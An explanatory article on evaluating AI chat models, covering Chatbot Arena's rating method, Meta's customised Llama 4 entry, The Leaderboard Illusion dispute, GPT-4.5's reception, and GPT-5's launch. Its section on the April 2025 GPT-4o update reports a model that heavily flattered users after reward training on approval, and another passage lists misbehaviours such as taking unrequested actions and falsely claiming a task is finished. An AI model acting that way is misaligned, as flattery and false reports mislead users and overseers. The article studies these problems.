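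An earlier method called VibeCheck, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, tried to measure the impressions themselves. A language model reads pairs of answers and lists traits on which they differ, such as formality, humour or use of examples. Similar traits are merged, and other language models judge which answer in each pair shows more of each trait. A statistical model then uses these judgments to predict which model wrote each answer and which answer people preferred. The pairs whose writers it misidentifies go back to the first step, in case they reveal a trait missing from the list.

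VibeCheck can turn a vague remark that a model "feels friendlier" into a measurable difference and show whether people's preferences correlate with it. As Itzhak and colleagues point out, VibeCheck describes these differences for a whole population, not for an individual user. Its results can also be wrong when its judges make mistakes. In one example, two models answered a question about which way a parabola opens, and the judge rated the wrong answer as more technically accurate.

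### When the model is better than its judge

Goedecke argues that people easily notice when someone less able than they are gets confused, but may not be able to tell whether a puzzling remark from someone more able is an insight or nonsense. If models improve steadily, a user should therefore see rapid progress until the models reach the user's own level, after which progress will seem to stop.

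Goedecke compares this to chess. He says he would lose to a chess program from the early 1980s. Without an objective measure of chess ability, he would have thought the programs stopped improving around then, although by his account modern ones have double the rating.

People can recognise work better than their own when it has a visible result or is easier to check than to produce. A weak chess player can't judge a grandmaster's moves but can let two programs play a hundred games and count the wins. Someone who could never find the two prime factors of a large number can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Few people could draw a pelican riding a bicycle by writing a list of coordinates, but anyone can see when its feet miss the pedals. Users can also keep a list of tasks that earlier models failed and notice when a new model succeeds.

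Such checks cover only what the judge can observe. An app may run well and still have a security flaw that only a specialist would find. The results of strategic advice or a large system's design may take years to appear, and nobody may ever learn how the alternative would have turned out. Goedecke's argument is strongest for this kind of work. The students in the study by Itzhak and colleagues had a milder version of the problem, as they found it hard to tell whether an answer met technical requests they didn't fully understand.

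Goedecke's experience suggests that the limit applies more to talking with a model than to working with it. He believes GPT-5 is smarter than the average person in most domains, but after months of work he could tell that its coding version solved more of his hard problems than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

An impression that progress has stopped is therefore weak evidence that it has, and no evidence that it continues unseen. Comparing when beginners and experts in a subject stop noticing improvements could help to separate the two explanations. Beginners should stop first if models are overtaking their judges, but both groups should stop at about the same time if progress has ended.

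## Chatbot Arena and the Llama 4 ranking

One person's verdict on a model depends on that person's prompts, priorities and ability to judge. Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, combines many people's verdicts into a rating for each model. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a visitor can pick one of the two anonymous answers, choose "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation before deciding. The site shows the models' names only after the vote and filters out conversations that mention a model or company by name. Its designers asked for a choice between two answers because a crowd of strangers would struggle to apply the same marking standard. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. The investment research firm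 Sacra puts the total at 82 million by June 2026.

### How votes become ratings

A plain count of wins would be unfair, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more often. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank athletes and players of online games. Each model has a rating R, and the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

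P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The predicted chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. Equal ratings give each model a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead gives the higher-rated model odds of ten to one. Arena chooses the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. It first used the Elo system from chess, and many people still call the scores Elo.

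The formula also ranks models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, it predicts that A will beat C four to one. But voters might prefer A's explanations to B's, B's poems to C's and C's code to A's, and a single score per model can't represent that cycle.

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, gives Arena's overall ranking for 31 August to 6 September 2026. Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was twelfth with 1489. Under the formula, the 18-point gap means that Fable 5's expected share of the votes between them, excluding ties, is 1/(1 + 10^(−18/400)), or about 52.6%. The last column below repeats the calculation for other models.

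| Position | Model | Rating | Votes | Fable 5's expected share against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 | – |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 | 50.4% |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 1492 ± 5 | 24,064 | 52.2% |
| 12 | Kimi K3 | 1489 ± 5 | 18,090 | 52.6% |
| 22 | Qwen3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 1480 ± 6 | 13,346 | 53.9% |

The confidence intervals of Fable 5 and Kimi K3 don't overlap, so voters probably prefer Fable 5, but only slightly. Ranking positions exaggerate such small differences. Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. By that rule, at least six models would have shared first place that week, and Kimi K3 would have been fifth because only four models had intervals entirely above its own. A company choosing a model for ordinary chat might reasonably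 ignore the ranking and compare prices. Qwen3.8 Max, for example, would win 46% of its votes against Fable 5, and its output cost about an eighth as much.

Voters separated the models much more clearly in Arena's ranking for front-end development (building web pages and app interfaces). GPT-6 Astra entered it in first place with 1797 points, and the tenth model had 1625, so Astra would be expected to win 73% of the votes between them. In the overall ranking, the first model would be expected to win 52% against the tenth. The models may differ more at front-end work, or people may find it easier to see that a page is broken than that an explanation is wrong. Either way, near-equal ratings in the overall ranking show only that voters hardly distinguish the models' answers to the prompts they bring, and the models could still differ in ability.

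### Second place, then 32nd

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), promoted Maverick's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That version, which was not the one people could download, ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison first attributed the ranking to the released Maverick, then added a correction because he had missed the words about an experimental version.

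Arena responded on 8 April with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the ranked model was customised to optimise for human preference, and that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the downloadable version, and said it was updating its policies to prevent a repeat. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the existing rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat.

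The published battles let outsiders see which answers voters had chosen. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released Maverick ranked 32nd when Arena added it, 30 places below the experimental model. Apart from the effect of any models that joined the list in between, that gap shows how much the customisation raised the model's rank among voters.

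The released model's benchmark results were middling to good. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models then on the organisation's index, which combines results from many tests. The index and Chatbot Arena include different models, so 15th and 32nd are not directly comparable, but neither is close to second.

The rating was probably accurate for the experimental model, since people voted blind and preferred its answers. Readers were wrong to apply it to a different product. Meta had disclosed the difference in a single phrase, which even an experienced commentator overlooked.

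### Why the best of many variants scores too high

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. The paper disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks. They began investigating after noticing that one of Cohere's open models appeared in fewer battles than proprietary ones.

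*The Leaderboard Illusion* combines records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena appeared to remove unreleased models from the data it shared, so the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes cast after such a question, so this did not affect the ratings. The researchers traced 27 private models to Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 to Google. A developer could test many variants privately and publish the score of only one.

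The count of 27 is approximate. For seven of the Meta models, four or fewer responses included the model's identity, and such responses can be misleading. For example, some of Arena's experimental systems, which pass each prompt to another company's model, generated responses identifying them as ChatGPT.

Testing many variants can raise a published score even if none of them is better than the rest. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model under different names. Each copy's measured rating will differ from the true one by a random amount, depending on who votes and what they ask. If the company keeps only the highest rating, it will usually keep one that was lucky. With normally distributed errors, the highest of the 27 ratings will be, on average, about two standard errors above the true rating.

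Singh and colleagues calculate that a rating based on n votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

| Identical variants tested | Average excess of the best one, in standard errors | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

A bonus of 13 points hardly changes how often voters would choose a model, since it turns an even contest into 51.8% to 48.2%. But it can change the ranking a great deal when the leaders are close. In the September 2026 table, 13 extra points would have tied the eighth-place model with Fable 5.

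Singh and colleagues also tried this on Chatbot Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, which received 1069 and 1052 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. In both cases, a company would have gained several places by publishing only the higher score.

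Variants normally differ in quality, which makes the gain larger but also means that a larger share of it is real. One of the paper's examples assumes that the true ratings of a company's variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 votes each, the top scorer of 27 variants would be about 42 points above their average. On average, about 38 of those points would reflect voters' real preference for that variant, and only about 4 would be luck. A company with many attempts would still beat an equally good company with one. Users would get most of the benefit if the company released the winning variant, but none if it released a different one, as Meta did.

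### Unequal access to the votes

Each battle also gives developers a sample of what people ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The companies with the most private variants collected more prompts, and Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On one day, GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles the researchers sampled. The highest daily share for the startup Reka was 3.3%. These are maximums from small daily samples, so they overstate the usual rates, but chance can't explain a tenfold difference.

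The prompts are useful because some of them recur. About 7% of those that Cohere's models received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To estimate the advantage of training on Arena data, the researchers trained three versions of a Cohere model that differed only in the share of that data in the final stage of training. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, compared with 42.7% for the version with 30% Arena data and 49.9% for the one with 70%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

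Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the training helped only with Arena's prompts. The evidence for this is weak, because training on real users' questions could well improve a chatbot for real users, and there is little reason to expect it to raise a score on a knowledge test. The experiment does show that a developer with more Arena data can do better on Arena-like prompts, so a rating partly reflects access to that data.

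The last complaint in "The Leaderboard Illusion" concerned models that had almost disappeared from the battles. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 models had taken part in an average of ten or fewer battles over seven weeks in spring 2025. Of the proprietary models, 80% were inactive or officially retired, compared with 88% of the open-weight ones.

An inactive model's rating is based on the prompts people sent while it was active, but prompts change over time. The share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. In a simulation with four imaginary models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others. The researchers had given the models sharply different strengths, so the simulation shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

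### Arena's objections

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* thanked the researchers for their recommendations but disputed several of their claims. LMArena was right about the size of the selection effect, which it estimated at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had claimed that testing ten variants could add about 100 points. That figure came from a simulation that assumed how much the variants differed in quality, so it didn't measure anything about Arena. Another passage of the paper gives about 50 points for 20 variants, which depends on the same kind of assumption.

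Arena also argued that the effect fades as new people vote, because only the votes from before the selection are biased. If a model is the luckiest of 27 after 3,000 votes and then collects 27,000 more, its excess shrinks from 13 points to about 1. But this takes time, and a launch gets most of its publicity in the first days. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to label the model's score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 fresh votes. If the earlier votes still counted, about 8 of the 13 points would remain when Arena removed the label.

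The two sides hardly disagree about the identical copies. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise. Singh and colleagues had argued that a company can benefit from such noise if it can hide one of the two results, and had never claimed that the copies differed in quality.

The dispute over open models was mostly about which models count as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. The paper counts fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with only their weights published (29.7%). Together they make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

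Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. This weakens the claim that Arena reserved private testing for a few developers. But Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories. If only some developers knew they could test several variants, they had an advantage even if Arena barred nobody else from doing so.

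Finally, Arena correctly noted that the training experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, not live votes. The 112% gain in the paper's abstract (from 23.5% to 49.9%) therefore supports no definite conclusion about Arena ratings. The NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* kept that figure, attributing it to ArenaHard, along with the 27 private variants and the unequal shares of data. Arena's reply did not dispute the count of 27. Arena explained the unequal exposure by saying that it deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

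The reply also said that Arena had always published results only for publicly available models. The Maverick ranking a few weeks earlier had been an exception.

### What voters reward

The experimental Maverick gained votes with long, formatted and friendly answers. A reader commenting on the newsletter thezvi suggested that the way to win on Arena was to start by praising the user, though this was an impression from reading the published battles rather than a count. Many people want thorough, well-organised and pleasant answers, so these traits are not faults in themselves. They become a problem when they win votes for an answer that is otherwise worse, or when companies train their models on the same approval.

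Arena's remedy, called style control, adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The calculation uses all the votes to estimate how strongly each feature attracts voters. A model's adjusted rating then predicts how often it would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against an average opponent, a lead of 70 points, with answers twice as long as the opponent's. If doubling the length is worth an estimated 50 points, based on votes across the site, the model's adjusted lead is 20 points, and its expected win rate when answers are equally long is only 53%.

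The adjustment corrects only for features that someone has chosen to measure, so counting words and headings doesn't correct for flattery or unjustified confidence. Software might be able to score an answer's tone, but it would have to distinguish deserved praise from flattery. The method can also correct too much. Longer answers may win partly because they contain more useful information, and the formula can't separate that effect from the effect of length itself.

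Style control also can't correct for mistakes that voters don't notice. Chiang and colleagues found that crowd votes agreed well with expert votes, but they tested this on models from 2023 and early 2024. Goedecke's argument implies that non-experts should find today's stronger models harder to judge.

A correction for style also cannot change what people ask. Conversations in the early data averaged 1.3 turns. In 2025 Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents and large programs. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 conversations that had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

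*Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well models perform in long tasks with serious consequences. Its claim about long tasks is well founded, at least for the chat rankings, but it overstates the role of persuasiveness, because voters can check some answers themselves, for example by testing whether the buttons on a web page work.

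### A business paid by the companies it ranks

Arena has since begun to measure longer tasks. According to Sacra, it launched an Agent Mode around May 2026, and by June people were exchanging 5 million turns a month with agents there. In October it added an alignment ranking. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) says the ranking covers three kinds of misbehaviour: taking actions the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task. A voter who sees only the final answer could miss all three, so the ranking addresses a weakness of preference votes. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. Anthropic's models had dominated the overall preference ranking a month earlier. The two rankings evidently measure different things, although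 the models had also changed in the meantime.

The site is free for individuals. In September 2025 the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that uses visitors' feedback to analyze in detail how models perform, for AI laboratories and other businesses. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, up from $30 million in January. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

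Arena therefore earns money from companies whose products it ranks. Sacra adds that customers pay based on usage, including the number of evaluation campaigns, battles and votes. This pricing gives Arena a financial reason to encourage repeated testing, which Singh and colleagues wanted it to limit to about three variants at a time.

Arena's public answer is that it sells independence. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), a summary of an interview with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, describes independence from the laboratories as the company's main defence against competitors. It also reports his argument that tens of millions of real votes make overfitting difficult. When Arena announced the October funding, it said the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use.

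This argument is partly convincing. A leaderboard that people suspected of selling places would soon lose its visitors and then its customers, and Arena can't tell anonymous voters which model to choose. But Arena decides which models appear, how often, when a score becomes public and how to correct for style. A large number of votes also doesn't prevent a company from tuning a model to please voters, as happened with Maverick. None of this is evidence that a payment has ever changed a rating.

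Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish the score of every variant a developer tests, with no option to withdraw any. This safeguard wouldn't depend on trusting Arena's motives. Readers could see whether a leading model was the best of two attempts or of 27, and judge its lead accordingly. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned clearer rules and the "provisional" label, but not publication of every score.

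## Three OpenAI releases of 2025: GPT-4.5, the GPT-4o update and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 as a preview for developers and subscribers paying $200 a month. The company described it as its largest and best model for chat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that it "won't crush benchmarks" but said it was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person.

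GPT-4.5 came from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini, had further training that taught them to write out a chain of steps before answering. The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) show what each approach was good for:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
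| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

Ars Technica's *It's a lemon* (2025) described GPT-4.5 as marginally better than GPT-4o at 30 times the price for input and 15 times the price for output. Those multiples match the prices in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025), which lists $75 and $150 per million tokens, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. But "marginally" understates a gain of 18 points on GPQA and 24 on SimpleQA. GPT-4.5 looked weak mainly next to o3-mini, which easily beat it at mathematics.

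OpenAI also expected GPT-4.5 to hallucinate less and reported hallucination rates on SimpleQA of 37.1% for GPT-4.5 and 61.8% for GPT-4o. For each model, this rate and the share of correct answers add up to almost 100%, so both models attempted nearly every question. GPT-4.5 therefore hallucinated less because it answered more questions correctly, not because it declined to answer more often.

Many early users praised GPT-4.5's writing. Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *On GPT-4.5*, a post in the newsletter thezvi. One tester called it the first model that could actually write, and the economist Tyler Cowen said he had laughed more at its output that week than at any human. Both knew which model they were using. In OpenAI's own comparisons, human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three categories. Under Arena's formula, these rates correspond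 to leads of 48 to 94 points.

### Karpathy's blind poll

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who no longer worked there, expected the improvement to be hard to pin down. He thought everything was about 20% better, as it had been between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To let other people judge, he posted answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five prompts on X, without saying which model had written which. *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* reproduces his announcement, in which he promised to reveal the models after eight hours. *GPT-4.5* (2025), an article on the financial site Investing.com, gives the results:

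| Prompt | Votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 mocks GPT-4, which replies | 56% |
| A stand-up routine about OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and mythology | 35% |
| A poem by a nostalgic, retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with imposter syndrome | 36% |

The result surprised Karpathy, who had found GPT-4.5 better in tone, rhythm and creativity. According to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), he suggested that testers with "high taste" noticed details that most voters missed. Others agreed, some rudely. Mowshowitz compared the answers himself and preferred GPT-4's on three of the five prompts, though he thought both answers to those three were bad. He believed that GPT-4.5 had better taste, but warned that the idea could become circular if good taste just means whatever people with taste prefer.

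The explanation could still be correct. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Nabeel Qureshi, who found the difference between the two poems stark and recalled studies in which people preferred GPT-4's poetry to that of great human poets. But Karpathy set up the poll and knew which model had written each answer, so his preference was not blind. A fair test would give unlabelled answers to people with a record of judging writing, such as magazine editors. If they agreed with one another and chose GPT-4.5, the poll's voters probably missed strengths in its answers.

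The poll was also weak evidence against GPT-4.5. If the two models were equally good and each prompt were a coin toss, GPT-4.5 would lose at least four of the five about 19% of the time. Its average share of the vote was 41%, and treating the five prompts as a sample gives a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 52%. More voters would hardly narrow that range, because they would judge the same ten answers.

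On 3 March another blind vote gave the opposite result. Sharma (2025) reports in *GPT 4.5 Becomes #1 on Chatbot Arena!* that GPT-4.5 entered the site in first place, with more than 3,200 votes. It also led with style control and, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*, in creative writing. Arena's visitors bring their own prompts, so the votes covered far more than five prompts. These votes and OpenAI's comparisons make it likely that people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o overall, by a modest margin.

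In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Karpathy said there was "an evaluation crisis" and that he didn't really know how good current models were. He thought SWE-bench Verified was good but too narrow, and that companies had begun to overfit to Arena. He had turned to vibe checks instead, but feared they were misleading because samples are small and testers tend to confirm what they already believe.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On GPT-4.5* objected that the paired answers were strikingly similar. This objection is more damaging, and it doesn't depend on who won the poll. After GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, by contrast, people quickly found and shared examples in which the new model was obviously better. The commenter's own notes from 2023 listed puzzles that GPT-3.5 had failed and GPT-4 solved. Nobody had needed taste to see those differences, so to the commenter, appealing to taste now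 looked like an admission of defeat.

Another commenter replied that people were wrong to compare GPT-4.5 with OpenAI's improved versions of GPT-4 instead of the March 2023 original. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-4.5 used about ten times the computing power of the original, although OpenAI released no figures. The commenter guessed that it used only three or four times as much as the newest models. Small steps can hide a large total improvement, so the similar answers aren't good evidence of a slowdown. This argument doesn't justify GPT-4.5's price, since customers were choosing between it and the other models available in 2025.

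### The GPT-4o update

Geekflare's *Is ChatGPT-4o Now the Best AI Model?* reports that GPT-4o soon overtook GPT-4.5, when a version dated 26 March gained 30 Arena points over its January predecessor. A month later, OpenAI updated GPT-4o again, but the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and OpenAI scores them using several reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

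An invented example shows how this can produce sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. Someone asks about a weak business plan. The existing signals give an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the approval signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w in the total, the flattering answer scores higher when

0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

which is true once w exceeds one third. Below that weight, training favours honesty, and above it, training favours flattery. A small change in the weights can therefore cause a large change in behaviour. OpenAI's early assessment was similar. It had made several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, and it believed that together they had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

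Before a release, OpenAI runs benchmarks and safety tests, has experts try the model in what it calls "vibe checks", and runs A/B tests. In these, a small share of users get the new version, and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The benchmarks and A/B tests for the GPT-4o update generally looked good, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the update because users seemed to like the model.

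*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, had won A/B tests against a handful of other candidates. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too much.

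The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning, which is harder to excuse than ignoring a vague feeling.

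OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites an OpenAI model designer who said the original system prompt also had unintended effects. Since OpenAI still replaced the model after changing the prompt, the prompt was probably only part of the problem.

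The A/B test probably showed accurately that people liked the answers in individual conversations. But someone who is told their idea is brilliant can't tell from that answer alone whether the model would praise any idea. They would have to ask about a deliberately bad one, as the cereal user did, or compare answers with other people. Users could do both once HH was public.

In a May 2025 post, Willison wrote that OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Interconnects explains that this was tempting because the company had something like hundreds of signals to review before a release, and models often seem odd during development, so relying on one qualitative judgement feels risky. The episode shows that a vibe check can catch a problem that the measurements miss. But OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about a model that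 later turned out to be fine, so it's unclear how much weight the next warning deserves.

Restoring the old version, known as GG, did not fully solve the problem. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG to avoid losing its gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG dated from late March and was probably the version that had passed GPT-4.5 on Arena. If so, some of its 30-point gain there may have come from flattery, although its better abilities could also have won votes.

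OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat behavioural problems, including those involving personality and deception, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. The commitment to block releases over behaviour matters most, because OpenAI had released HH even though it failed a vibe check.

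### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and its number led people to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But OpenAI had released many models since GPT-4, including GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article published on launch day, described an industry-wide shift from giant leaps to incremental gains. Later that month, Willison quoted a press column that described "a lingering sense of disappointment".

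Some of the disappointment with GPT-5 came from how OpenAI launched it. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was a system with a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the router chose based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed, and requests such as "think hard about this". *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that the router failed at launch. A user whose hard question went to the fast model would have judged GPT-5 without seeing what its reasoning model could do.

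OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT without notice, and it restored them for paying users after the router failed. Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o found GPT-5 colder, partly because OpenAI had deliberately made it less validating and more willing to push back against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite a comparison by psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media, which found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. The coldness was therefore a poor measure of the model's quality, although it mattered to people who wanted a companion.

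Blind comparisons helped to separate opinions of GPT-5 from reactions to its launch. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a site that hid which model had written each answer. Early results shared on social media were split. The site used GPT-5 without reasoning, so it tested the fast model's style more than the system's ability to solve hard problems. GPT-5 took first place on Arena's text leaderboard, according to *AISN #61*, an issue of an AI safety newsletter.

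Programmers took longer to judge GPT-5. By November, Goedecke considered it and its coding version, GPT-5-Codex, strong enough to have broken Anthropic's monopoly on coding agents. He has little trust in launch benchmarks because he is fairly confident that no big company releases a model without some test on which it beats its competitors. His reversal is good evidence that early impressions were wrong about coding. But he preferred GPT-5-Codex, so some of the improvement he noticed may have come from the extra work on that version.

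### Had progress stalled?

Independent tests at launch gave the pessimists some support. Wildeford noted in *GPT-5* that the model scored about the same as its rivals from Google and xAI on GPQA and failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Its lead on a test of research skills was within the margin of error. It beat earlier models on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but only by as much as the existing trend predicted. These results show that OpenAI no longer had a clear lead, but not that the field had slowed, since a company can lose its lead when competitors improve quickly.

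METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress over time by estimating the length of task that each model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

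METR's estimate for any one model is imprecise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which followed in November, it was 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 to 350 minutes. The ends of that range are more than two doublings apart, or about a year of progress at the rate METR then estimated, one doubling every 165 days. Detecting a change in the trend therefore requires evidence from many models rather than a single release.

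METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more tasks and new software. It raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which would put it at about three and a half hours, and lowered the estimates for some versions of GPT-4. Both changes make the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 look larger than it did in August 2025. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell to 131 days, though METR found and corrected another mistake in its calculations in March 2026.

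Epoch AI compared the benchmark gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and found dramatic improvements in both. It called its approach naive because the two comparisons used different benchmarks, chosen for their prominence at the time. The comparison still helps explain the disappointment with GPT-5, because GPT-4 was more than two years old when GPT-5 appeared, whereas o3 was only four months old. Users who had followed each release saw a much smaller step than those who had last used GPT-4 would have.

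Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, had already called GPT-4.5 a "nothing burger". He has long argued that larger networks will not be enough and that AI also needs structured reasoning and symbol manipulation. His best evidence is GPT-4.5, which probably used about ten times the computing power of GPT-4. People still struggled to find examples that showed the difference, and OpenAI's reasoning models beat it at mathematics. GPT-5 then combined both kinds of model but had no clear lead over rivals.

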